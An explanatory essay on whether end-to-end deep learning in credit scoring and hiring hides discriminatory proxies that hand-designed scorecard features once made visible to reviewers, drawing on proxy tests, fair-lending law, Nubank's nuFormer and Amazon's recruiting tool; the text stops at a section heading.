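# Whether end-to-end deep learning hides discriminatory inputs that hand-designed features made visible

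## Features, learned representations and discrimination

A credit-scoring model uses statistics to turn information about a loan applicant into a number, which the lender uses to decide whether to lend and at what price. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), large US retailers and finance companies began using these models in the late 1950s, and most of the country's largest banks and card issuers used them by the end of the 1970s. Employers now use similar models to help screen job applicants, and courts use them to help estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The law forbids basing many of these decisions on race, sex and certain other characteristics, so regulators, auditors and the institutions themselves review the models for discrimination.

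For decades, the natural place to start reviewing a model for discrimination was its list of inputs. People had chosen and named those inputs, so anyone with access to the list could object to any of them. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, removes much of that human choice. The network takes in nearly raw text, images or transaction records and learns its own intermediate quantities, which have no names. This has led to the suspicion that deep learning hides discrimination that older models made visible. The suspicion is plausible, but it combines several claims about old models, new models and the tools for examining them, and some of those claims are much better supported than others.

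### One loan application, two systems

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,200 a month on existing debts, and has used 65 percent of the limit on her credit cards.

In the older kind of system, an analyst decides in advance which quantities matter, such as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, here 1,200 divided by 4,000, or 0.30. That ratio is a *feature*, a measured or computed quantity that a model uses to make a prediction. Choosing and computing features by hand is called *feature engineering*. According to the Federal Reserve's report, model builders can derive hundreds of candidate features from a credit record, but they keep only the best predictors, typically eight to fifteen. They then divide each feature into ranges and use past loans to work out how many points each range deserves. The resulting model, called a scorecard, adds up an applicant's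 points.

Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, printed a complete one. It has 16 features, and they built it from credit-bureau data on about 10,000 US customers who had asked for home-equity credit lines. Every applicant starts with 385 points. Someone who has used more than 59.4 percent of her revolving credit loses 13 points, and someone who has used less than 26.3 percent gains 8. An applicant who has never fallen behind on more than 95.4 percent of her accounts gains 5; at 58.4 percent or below she loses 24. The total converts into odds that the borrower will stay out of serious arrears:

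odds = 50 × 2^((score − 500) / 20)

A score of 500 therefore means odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points doubles them. The woman using 65 percent of her credit can see from the table that paying her cards down to 20 percent would add 21 points and slightly more than double her estimated odds. Neither she nor an auditor needs special software to work this out. Bücker and colleagues give that as one reason logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, was still the industry's gold standard in 2020. Because the score is a plain sum, a lender can show how many points each input contributed to any rejected applicant's score.

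*E.T.-RNN* (Babaev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network built to score credit applicants for a large European bank. The network uses up to the last 800 of the applicant's card payments rather than features such as a debt-to-income ratio. Each payment is a row of entries such as the amount, currency, country, time, type of merchant and bank branch that issued the card. One row might record a payment of 230 euros at a French restaurant at 16:40. The network converts the entries that are categories, such as "restaurant", into short lists of numbers. It then processes the rows in order, updating a running list of numbers at each payment, and a simple final layer turns the last version of that list into a score. Babaev and colleagues took the design from language processing, treating the customer as a text and each payment as a word.

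This is *end-to-end learning*, which trains one model to go from raw data to the decision and form its own features on the way. No one programmed the network to compute spending on restaurants or the regularity of a salary. Training adjusted all its parts together until the scores were right more often. The final list of numbers is a *learned representation* of the applicant, because training determined how the network represents her. If the woman asked why the bank had turned her down, an analyst could print the list, but it would be a column of decimals with no headings.

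In return, the bank gets accuracy, which is usually measured by the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.83, so given a random customer who defaulted and a random customer who repaid, it rates the defaulter as the worse risk about 83% of the time.

### Why learned features took over

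Lending was late to adopt learned features. Computer vision researchers spent more than a decade relying on hand-made procedures for turning pictures into features, such as the Canny edge detector and SIFT, which describes distinctive patches of an image. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that learned features replaced these because human ingenuity can achieve only so much against an algorithm that evaluates millions of choices automatically. The turning point came in 2012, when a deep network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large test of object recognition, from 26.1 to 15.3 percent (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, *Representation Learning*, 2012). A Microsoft speech recognition system based on deep learning cut the word error rate on one benchmark from 27.4 to 18.5 percent with the same amount of training data.

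Language processing followed a few years later. Before 2018, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), a typical system passed text through a chain of modules that split it into sentences and words, reduced the words to their root forms, labeled the parts of speech and parsed the grammar. Programmers wrote many of these modules by hand or trained them separately. A single network trained end to end saves that labor and, given enough data, performs better, because training can adjust every layer for the final task. The same work says that losing the separate modules also makes the system's decisions harder to interpret.

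Learned features also lack names for a technical reason. Ten separate categories can distinguish ten kinds of input, while ten units that can each be on or off, in any combination, can distinguish up to 1,024. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of coding a distributed representation and attribute much of the power of neural networks to it. Because the information often lies in the pattern across many units, a single unit need not match anything a person would recognize. This is a common result of training, but it isn't mathematically necessary. Bengio and colleagues hoped for representations that disentangle the underlying factors behind the data. A network that did so completely would have features people could name.

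Learned features have not proved better everywhere. On the tabular credit-bureau data that Bücker and colleagues used, the scorecard did surprisingly well against more complex methods, and Babaev and colleagues themselves see no need for a sophisticated network when the data comes from an application form. The move to learned features matters most where the data is too plentiful and fine-grained for people to summarize by hand.

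### Protected attributes and proxies

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. In US credit law, these include sex, race, national origin, religion and marital status; lenders may consider age, within limits. Leaving such an attribute out of a model is easy, but leaving out everything correlated with it is harder. A *proxy* carries information about a protected attribute. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives ZIP code and surname as examples of proxies for race. Each is a *simple proxy* because it is a single feature. A *complex proxy* is a set of features that reveals the attribute only in combination. For example, the types of shop a customer visits, the hours at which she pays and the branch that issued her card might each carry little information about her sex or ethnicity but a good deal when combined.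 Bücker and colleagues cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, about models that arrive at combinations of borrower characteristics that are merely correlates of race or gender.

US law has recognized two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender requires a higher score from women. *Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. For example, a bank that refuses all mortgages below a certain size, with no business need to do so, might turn away far more Black applicants than white ones even if no one there considered race.

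Whether credit law allows disparate-impact claims is now in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule removed the regulation's "effects test" and declared that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the notice at the head of the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the amendments as the most significant since the regulation took effect. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them. If the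 rule survives, a claim under the act will have to show disparate treatment, and unequal results alone will not be enough. It would then matter more what information a model uses and whether anyone can find that out.

### The claim in four premises

The mathematician Jeremy Kun raised an early version of this worry in a 2015 blog post. Kun looked at a diagram of an image-tagging network, which builds complicated shapes from simple combinations of pixel values, and asked whether there was any reasonable way to tell if such features encode "discriminatory information". Kun considered the question open.

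Spelled out, the argument that deep learning hides discrimination runs as follows:

1. A list of designed features let reviewers see discriminatory inputs.
2. End-to-end learning removes that list.
3. Learned features carry and use protected attributes that nobody chose.
4. Interpretability methods, the techniques for working out what a network has computed and why, do not fully restore the view.

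The argument needs all of these premises. If reviewers could never see much in the list of features, deep learning has taken little away from them. Kun's own post gives some reason to think so, because Kun also points out there that deleting race from the data does not stop an algorithm from learning it. A list may also be too long to review item by item. Babaev and colleagues, for example, created nearly 7,000 features by hand for one of the models they compared with their network. If networks learn nothing about race or sex, or learn it but don't use it, there is no discrimination of this kind to hide. In the third premise, "carry" and "use" need separate evidence, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The fourth premise describes the state of a technology, so it could have been true in 2015 and false now.

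Models that use hand-designed features can also be opaque. Kun's complaint about opacity covered methods such as boosting and support vector machines, which often work on features that people designed. Boosting combines many small decision trees, so a reviewer of a boosted credit model can read the name of every input and still have no simple way to tell how the model combines them. Some of the opacity that people blame on end-to-end learning therefore predates it and would remain if every bank went back to hand-designed features.

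### What a reviewer may want to see

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "see". A reviewer may want to know what data goes into a model, what information the model extracts from that data, or what changes the decision. Du and colleagues make a similar distinction between discrimination that can be traced to particular inputs and discrimination that has to be diagnosed inside the representation. For the second kind, they propose checking whether the network has captured a protected attribute, then measuring how much that attribute contributes to the prediction.

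A neural network can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, although ophthalmologists can find no cue to it there. A reviewer could examine all the pixels in the image without learning what the network extracts from them. Even a reviewer who knew that the network could tell men from women would not know whether it gave them different diagnoses.

The scorecard's table, by contrast, shows both the data used and its effect on the decision, listing each feature beside its points. But it does not show how much the 16 features jointly reveal about an applicant's sex. Measuring that would require a statistical test on a sample of applicants whose sex was known.

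The loan network's input data is still easy to inspect. Babaev and colleagues count 12 input features, fewer than the scorecard has. The network no longer has the scorecard's list of quantities computed between the raw records and the score, or the weight each one carried. The second premise holds only for that intermediate list.

Babaev and colleagues go further and call their method fair, arguing that it cannot discriminate on demographic grounds because it uses no demographic information. But a network may be able to infer demographic traits from a year of card payments, which record where a person shops, travels and banks. The retina example shows that networks can find information in data that people cannot. Babaev and colleagues measured accuracy and the bank's financial gain, but they did not test whether the network's representation contained information about sex or ethnicity, or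 compare its scores between groups.

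## What a list of hand-designed features shows a reviewer and what it misses

*Input review* means checking a model for discrimination by examining the list of features that go into it. It works best on a short scorecard with named features and visible points, such as this invented one:

| Feature | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit used | under 30% / 30–60% / over 60% | +15 / 0 / −15 |
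| Debt-to-income ratio | under 0.35 / 0.35 or more | +10 / −10 |
| Length of credit history | under 5 years / 5–15 years / over 15 years | −10 / 0 / +10 |
| ZIP code | on list 1 / on list 2 | +10 / −10 |

Every applicant starts with 500 points. As on Bücker and colleagues' scorecard, a score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1, and the odds double with every 20 additional points. Suppose the woman from the earlier example, with 65 percent of her card limit used and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30, also has an eight-year credit history and lives in a ZIP code on list 2. She scores 500 − 15 + 10 + 0 − 10 = 485, which means odds of about 30 to 1. At an address on list 1 she would score 505, or about 59 to 1, so her address alone halves her estimated odds.

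A reviewer can object to that line without any statistics. ZIP codes are a familiar proxy for race in the United States, where lenders have historically refused loans by neighborhood. Federal appraisal maps once gave the lowest rating to areas with even a small Black population, as the legal scholar Talia Gillis recounts in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). The reviewer can ask who drew up the two lists, compare them with census figures and have the lender remove the feature.

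Length of credit history is harder to judge. Older people tend to have longer histories, so the feature carries information about age. But it is also clearly relevant to creditworthiness, and it is one of the five quantities used to calculate the basic FICO score, the standard US credit score. A reviewer can see from the scorecard that the feature is used, but still has to decide whether it should be.

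### How lenders sort their variables

Lenders with many variables turn such judgments into lists. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), drawing on earlier research by Black and colleagues, reports that institutions often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". They sort the variables using human judgment and improvised statistics, and practitioners complain that regulators have given them no concrete metric.

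Sharma, who works for the online lending company Upstart, proposes one. It measures a feature's *proxy capacity*, the extent to which someone could work out a protected attribute from that feature. The reviewer divides the feature's values into ranges, finds the share of people in each range who belong to the protected group, and takes the highest share. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold

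T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the reviewer demands. Suppose a minority group makes up 20 percent of applicants but 60 percent of those on ZIP code list 2. The odds that an applicant belongs to the group rise from 20:80 to 60:40, so an address on list 2 multiplies them by six. If the reviewer sets B at 3, the threshold is 43 percent and the ZIP code feature fails. At a B of 19, the threshold is 83 percent and it passes.

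The formula adjusts for the size of the group. A fixed cutoff of 95 percent would require evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent, so proxies for small minorities would almost always pass. Sharma lets the lender choose B, which sets where the red list begins, and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

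The method finds proxies that ordinary correlation misses. In one test on artificial data, members of the protected group clustered in a narrow band of a feature's values. The highest share was 86 percent, above the threshold of 83, yet the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. Its AUC for predicting membership was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A reviewer who relied on either the correlation or the AUC would have put the feature on the green list.

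Something similar happened in UCI Adult, a public dataset drawn from US census records. Sharma compared the new test with mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Coming from the United States scored higher on mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than coming from China, India or Vietnam did, because the measure averages over everyone in the data and few of them come from those three countries. Sharma's test flagged all three. It also flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female, which anyone reading the list would have caught.

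Sharma also offers an alternative to deleting a proxy, which is to adjust its values. In 2018 census data on Californians, about 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with 12 percent of everyone. Education narrowly failed the test with B set at 3, but would have passed easily with B at 19. Deleting education from a model that predicted income lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead trained a small neural network to shift each person's education value by an amount computed from their other features, so that the group no longer stood out in any range of values. At three settings, this lowered the group's highest share in any range to between 24 and 14 percent and kept between 89 and 51 percent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

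The adjustment makes the inputs harder to review. A reviewer would still see "education" on the list, but its value would now come partly from a network's calculation on other columns. The method also relies on the remaining features jointly carrying information about the group, and it leaves that information in the model. Sharma's test covers only simple proxies.

### The input accountability test

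Most variables that help to predict default correlate with some protected attribute, so a reviewer who struck out every correlated feature would have few left. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose a rule for deciding which correlations a lender may keep. They take it from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a US Supreme Court case about prison guards. The prison needed strong guards and used height as a stand-in for strength. Female applicants sued and won. Height does predict strength, but on Bartlett and colleagues' reading, the height requirement penalized women more than the need for strength could justify.

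Their *input accountability test* turns that reasoning into two regressions. The first splits height into a part that strength explains and a remainder, ε:

height = α × strength + ε

The second checks whether the remainder differs between men and women:

ε = β₀ + β₁ × female

If a woman is as strong as a man but four inches shorter, the four inches end up in the remainder. If women are systematically shorter than equally strong men, β₁ is not zero and the employer must drop height. For a loan, the lender replaces strength with the economic fundamentals of repayment, such as income, wealth and existing debt, and runs the test on each additional variable.

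Bartlett and colleagues have a legal reason for working on the inputs. Under the framework Congress and the Supreme Court developed for employment, a practice that produces unequal results must serve a business necessity. Lenders' lawyers often advise choosing the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models, but that doesn't show that each variable serves a business necessity. Bartlett and colleagues argue that correcting the scores by group afterward is illegal, citing *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the results. Screening the variables beforehand avoids both problems.

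They tried the test on about 300,000 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe. A model using only the fundamentals had an AUC of 0.722. Adding variables about occupation, purchases, housing, family and the application itself raised it to 0.743. With so many loans, even a trivial difference between men and women would be statistically significant, so they compared a randomly chosen woman with a randomly chosen man and ignored departures of up to one percentage point from an even chance. Only 3 of 37 variables failed: a loan-to-value ratio from earlier purchases, being in a non-civil marriage, and giving an employer's phone number. Dropping them lowered the AUC to 0.741, losing about 12 percent of the improvement.

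That is a small loss, but one of the remaining variables shows why reviewers also need to see variable names. Being a widow lowered an applicant's estimated risk, and women were more likely to be widows, so the variable did not work against women and passed. But marital status is itself a protected attribute in US credit law, so an American reviewer would object to "widow" on reading it, before running any regression.

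Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that a lender may be unable to observe some of the fundamentals, and that errors in measuring them end up in the remainder and distort the test. The test also examines only one variable at a time, and they leave interactions between variables for later work.

### Gillis's case against input review

Gillis argues that reviewing inputs no longer works once lenders use machine learning. She says US fair-lending law developed around inputs, and that even in disparate-impact cases, courts that find unequal results soon turn to the variables that caused them. Lenders also defend themselves by pointing to their inputs. After a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times his wife's, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender".

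To find out how useful such a reply is, Gillis simulated a lender, using a method she developed with Jann Spiess. The data came from 1990 mortgage applications in the Boston area, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston supplemented with a survey. Her lender trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with more than 40 variables each, then used it to predict the default risk of another 2,000. The data did not record who had defaulted. Gillis instead estimated default rates from the original lenders' decisions to approve or reject and scaled them to match published figures, so her results about default risk are illustrative.

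Gillis's results about protected attributes do not depend on the simulated defaults. She removed age from the data and used the remaining variables to predict whether each applicant was above or below the area's median age, with an AUC of 0.84. The AUC for predicting whether an applicant was married was 0.9. Most of the variables were traditional, and she expects purchase histories and other new data to reveal more. A lender could truthfully tell a reviewer that its list included neither age nor marital status, even though the variables on the list together predicted both well.

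An AUC for 40 variables together does not show whether the prediction depends mostly on one obvious proxy, which a reviewer could find and delete. Gillis tested a version of that remedy for race by deleting race and then the ten variables most strongly correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white applicants narrowed but did not close, and part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar predictions. Gillis concludes that checking correlations one at a time misses the ways variables combine. This is weaker evidence than the AUCs, because if the groups differ in ordinary risk factors such as debt, a gap will remain even in a model that infers nothing about race.

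She also questioned whether reviewers can recognize a proxy. She predicted whether borrowers were Black, first from ZIP code areas alone and then from the loan data, and reports that the loan data did better. But the AUCs in her text are 0.86 for ZIP code areas and 0.79 for the loan data, which would mean the ZIP code areas did better. The article probably swapped the two figures, since its description of the accuracy curves agrees with its conclusion. Whichever figure is correct, the loan data predicted race far better than chance, so removing ZIP code from the list would leave in much of the information about race.

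Removing race can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis gives the example of a lender that cannot observe ability and uses college attendance instead, when colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a white group and a minority group each have 100 people, 50 of them with high ability. High-ability people default 2 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. Only high-ability people attend college, but colleges admit 40 of the 50 in the white group and 20 of the 50 in the minority group.

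A lender that sees only college attendance assigns the same risk, 7.7 percent, to everyone who did not go. Its average prediction is 5.4 percent for the white group and 6.6 percent for the minority group. A lender that also sees race can take into account that the minority applicants without college include more high-ability people, and it correctly predicts an average of 6 percent for each group. Gillis doesn't claim that including race always helps, and she doubts that it would be legal. But a reviewer who confirms that race is not on the list still doesn't know whether leaving it out helps or hurts minority applicants.

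A stricter input review would allow only variables on an approved list. When Gillis restricted her simulated lender to a few traditional variables, its predictions became less accurate and clustered closer to the average. She argues that such a list could also hurt people with little credit history, who are disproportionately members of racial minorities. FICO scores, for example, count mortgage payments but not rent paid on time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that one lender's model using nontraditional data approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, and that average interest rates on the approved loans were 16 percent lower.

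Gillis expects the input accountability test to be stricter still, perhaps so strict that it would rule out individual pricing altogether. The Eastern European trial gives that prediction little support, since it removed only 3 of 37 variables. However, the trial exempted income, credit scores and the other fundamentals from testing, and it tested only for bias against women. Gillis's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the test requires a lender to know which variables are fundamentals, and no one has a complete model of why people repay. Research on small loans in poor countries suggests, for instance, that borrowers may default less when they have to repay in public. Without a complete model, someone has to decide by intuition which variables the test will treat as legitimate. Gillis would have regulators test the model's outcomes instead.

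### Two harmless features that identify a group

Checking features one by one can fail completely. Suppose a lender asks two yes-or-no questions, and each of the four possible pairs of answers comes from a quarter of applicants. Applicants whose two answers match belong to group A, and the rest belong to group B.

| | Second answer: yes | Second answer: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer: yes** | Group A | Group B |
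| **First answer: no** | Group B | Group A |

Of the people who give any one answer to either question, half are in group A and half in group B. Each feature has zero correlation with the group and would pass Sharma's test, because no single answer makes either group more likely. Together, the two features identify the group exactly, which makes them a complex proxy.

Even a simple model can discriminate with this pair of features. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points for each yes and the lender approves everyone with at least 15. Only applicants with two yeses qualify, and all of them are in group A. The lender therefore approves half of group A and no one in group B, even though both groups average 10 points. If the lender lowers the cutoff to 5, it approves all of group B and half of group A. Both features have the same visible weight, and a reviewer could read every line of the scorecard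 without finding anything to object to.

Real data seldom contains such an exact pattern. More often, many weak clues together indicate group membership. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of applicants, and each of ten traits is 1.3 times as common inside the group as outside it. One trait raises the chance that an applicant belongs to the group from 20 to about 25 percent, which would worry few reviewers. If the traits are independent within each group, an applicant with all ten has a 78 percent chance of belonging to the group.

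Reviewers could also check combinations of features, but even the number of pairs grows quickly. The 16 features on Bücker and colleagues' scorecard form 120 pairs, and the nearly 7,000 that Babaev and colleagues made by hand form more than 24 million. Gillis ran a more practical check, training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the features at once. This requires data on the protected attribute, which lenders rarely have, so they usually estimate race from names and addresses.

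### From carrying information to using it

Another drawback of testing whether the whole list predicts the group is that almost every long list will fail. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, note that with enough features, one can expect to predict any protected attribute. A ban on all such lists would rule out most machine learning. Datta and colleagues instead look for *proxy use*, which occurs when an intermediate step in a model's calculation is strongly associated with a protected attribute and affects the result.

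They explain the idea with four imaginary banks in a city where two ZIP codes are mostly white and two are mostly Black. One bank uses race openly. Another lends only in the two white ZIP codes. A third lends in one white and one Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban. The last bank targets the white ZIP codes but hides the pattern by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, so its offers show no association with race.

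A reviewer who reads the list of inputs will catch the bank that uses race openly. The bank that lends only in white areas and the bank that lends only in the suburbs both list "ZIP code", so the reviewer cannot tell them apart from the lists alone. Comparing offer rates would distinguish them, but it would clear the bank that disguises its use of race. To catch that bank, the reviewer has to find the step that sorts applicants into white and Black areas.

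Datta and colleagues start from a strict definition. A variable X is a *perfect proxy* for a protected attribute Z if each can be computed from the other without error:

Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(X = g(Z)) = 1

for some functions f and g. Requiring both directions keeps the definition from condemning too much. In this city a ZIP code reveals a person's race, but race does not reveal which of two ZIP codes the person lives in, so the full ZIP code is not a perfect proxy. The answer to "Is this one of the white ZIP codes?" is. A variable x has *influence* if changing it alone can change the result, so that f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y) for some values x₁ and x₂ and some fixed setting y of the other inputs.

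The definition also covers the two yes-or-no questions. Neither answer alone is a proxy for the group, but the step "Do the answers match?" is a perfect proxy, and a model that bases its decision on that step is using a proxy. The scorecard with a cutoff of 15 is less clear-cut, because two yeses guarantee that an applicant is in group A, but half of group A did not answer yes to both questions. Datta and colleagues accept that requiring a perfect proxy is too strict in practice and treat it as a starting point.

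After proxy use is found, people still have to decide whether it is discrimination, for example by judging whether a business necessity excuses it. Datta and colleagues leave that decision outside the mathematics. They prove that no definition based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can meet a set of natural requirements for proxy use, so a reviewer needs the program itself. Their detection method searches the program's steps, and they have applied it to decision trees, random forests and logistic regression.

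### How much there was to lose

Even a complete list of feature names helps only if reviewers understand what each feature measures. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that simple linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks. Reviewers may then be able to follow the formula without understanding the quantities in it. For example, a feature might be the logarithm of the ratio between two measures of how much a customer's weekend spending varies. Few reviewers could tell from its name and weight whether it favors married people. A network that takes in individual payments at least starts with inputs that reviewers recognize.

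A long list of features is also hard to review. Gillis mentions a car-loan company that went from a few variables to 2,700, and reviewers can do little with a list that long except search it for suspicious words. Knowing the whole formula may not help much either. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, point out that for many machine-learning methods there is no general answer to which variables matter, because "importance" can mean several different things.

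In traditional lending, the list of features often covered only part of the decision. Around 2008, plaintiffs in a series of lawsuits accused mortgage companies of charging Black and Hispanic borrowers more than others. The company set a base rate for each borrower, which its employees and brokers could then raise, and the plaintiffs blamed this discretion. Gillis and Spiess note that the courts treated the brokers' individual decisions as a black box and examined only the policy that allowed them. Automation improves on that in one respect, because a lender can prove that a protected attribute never entered a program, which it cannot do for an employee who has met the applicant.

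Hand-designed features made discriminatory inputs visible mainly when those inputs were protected attributes or simple proxies on a list short enough to read. This was useful because reviewers could remove a ZIP code or a marriage variable before anyone lost a loan because of it, and on a scorecard they could see how many points it was worth. The list never revealed complex proxies. Reviewers can reveal those by trying to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs at once. This check does not use the features' names, so a reviewer with the right data can also run it on raw card payments.

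## What changes when a model learns from raw data

The second premise is that end-to-end learning removes the list of features that reviewers used to read. One way to check this is to look at nuFormer, a model that helps Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, make credit decisions about more than 100 million customers. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it.

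### How nuFormer turns payments into a score

Nubank's earlier model used 291 named features, such as credit-bureau scores and average spending over a given period. LightGBM, a program that builds boosted decision trees, combined them to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. nuFormer makes the same prediction from the same features plus the customer's raw transactions.

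The system first converts each transaction into *tokens*, the small units that language models work with. One token records whether money came in or went out, another places the amount in one of 21 ranges, and three more give the month, the day and the weekday. The payment's description follows as ordinary text, split into words and fragments of words. A $40 payment to a grocery shop on Sunday, March 1 might become:

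out · amount range 9 · March · 1 · Sunday · GREEN · MARK · ET

The average transaction takes up 14 tokens. The model can process 2,048 at once, or roughly 150 transactions.

These tokens go into a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models. During pre-training, it learns to predict each token in a customer's history from the ones before it, without data on who defaulted. To predict well, it has to capture regularities, such as a salary that arrives on the fifth of each month and a rent payment that follows two days later. Nubank trained the model on about 500 billion tokens. The model's output at the last token, a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger version, is the learned representation of the customer.

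The 291 named features go through a second network, which produces its own list of numbers. A few final layers combine the two lists into a prediction. Nubank then trained all the parts together on 203 million past cases, although it adjusted only a small set of added weights in the transformer. Braithwaite and colleagues call this *joint fusion*.

nuFormer's AUC was 1.25 percent higher than the earlier model's, in relative terms. If the old AUC had been 0.80, for example, the new one would be 0.81. That sounds small, but Braithwaite and colleagues put it at three times the improvement from a typical successful launch, and it required no new sources of data. Nubank now uses the model for every customer in one of its markets. Nu's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026), a company announcement, adds that nuFormer is live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil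 and is expanding to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia.

Nubank kept using its list of named features when it adopted deep learning, and those features contributed more to the model's performance than the raw transactions did. In a smaller experiment with 10 million cases, removing the named features lowered the AUC by 2.83 percent, compared with 0.96 percent for removing the transactions.

But the list is shrinking, because many of the features that Nubank's analysts computed from transactions duplicate what the transformer learns. The bank can drop 90 percent of those duplicates without losing accuracy. The bureau scores stay, but the dropped features are named summaries of how people spend their money, where a reviewer might look for traces of religion or family life.

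### What a column called "description" can contain

Suppose the woman applying for a loan made three payments in March:

| Date | Amount | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, March 1 | −$40 | ST BRIGID PARISH OFFERING |
| Tuesday, March 10 | −$75 | LAKESIDE WOMENS CLINIC |
| Friday, March 13 | −$200 | QUICKREMIT MANILA |

In the older kind of system, an analyst might turn these payments into two features, "number of outgoing payments" (3) and "total spending" ($315). A reviewer would find little to object to in either name, and the calculation no longer includes the parish, the clinic or Manila. To make the model use the parish, the analyst would have had to create a feature with a name like "payments to religious organizations", which the reviewer could then have struck out.

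In the new system, the reviewer gets a list that reads "amount, date, description". None of those names refers to a protected attribute, but the descriptions hint at the woman's religion, her sex and perhaps her national origin. No one at the bank had to decide to use these clues, because they were already in the description column and training determined whether they would affect her score.

European privacy regulators have worried about payment records for similar reasons. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2020) issued guidelines on data protection in payment services. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the guidelines' examples of revealing payments include donations to churches and political parties, union fees, psychiatrists' bills and purchases that indicate a person's sexual orientation. The guidelines also cover patterns that appear only when many payments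 are combined, which is how a complex proxy works.

Older models were easier to review partly because the technology was limited. Braithwaite and colleagues point out that traditional credit models handle text badly, so lenders often discarded transaction descriptions. No one needed a rule against scoring people on their church donations when the software couldn't use them. Even Babaev and colleagues' loan network identified merchants only by type, which is much less specific than a description that names the parish.

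Some lenders did use such details on purpose. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2008), alleged that CompuCredit, which marketed subprime credit cards, failed to disclose properly that it would monitor new customers' purchases for 90 days and might cut their credit limits using a "behavioral" scoring model. *Buy Amway Products, Get Drink, Play Pool*, a blog post about the case from the think tank CEI, lists marriage counselors, bars, pool halls, pawn shops and tire-retreading shops among the services that could count against a customer. The allegation concerned secrecy, and customers could not see the list. But because the list named each category, anyone who obtained it could object that seeing a marriage counselor is a clue to marital status. A neural network trained on the same purchases might learn the same penalty without anyone defining marriage counselors as a category.

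### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon built a hiring tool that falls between a scorecard and nuFormer. It learned for itself which words to reward and penalize, but people could read those words. Dastin (2018) described the tool in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project.

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building a tool that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. It trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and taught each model to recognize about 50,000 terms. By 2015, Amazon realized that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés that included the word "women's", as in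 "women's chess club", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

A reviewer who asked for the inputs before training would have been told "résumés", or given a list of 50,000 terms with no sign of which ones would matter. After training, the engineers could identify the word "women's" and edit the programs to treat it neutrally.

Other terms were less obvious. The tool favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often on their résumés. Few people reading a list of 50,000 words would suspect "captured". Finding it requires counting how often men and women use each word, much like the test Sharma proposes for simple proxies. Dastin's sources also said that neutralizing particular terms would not necessarily keep the models from finding other discriminatory ways to sort candidates.

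Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool was biased, and it also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

nuFormer's tokens are readable too, and an engineer can look up the one for "parish". However, the transformer mixes that token with hundreds of others across 24 layers before anything resembling a credit score comes out. Nowhere in the model is there an entry for how many points "parish" is worth. This is a bigger loss than the missing input list, and it is also a problem for a lender that has to give a rejected applicant its reasons.

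### Revolut, Visa and the missing fairness tests

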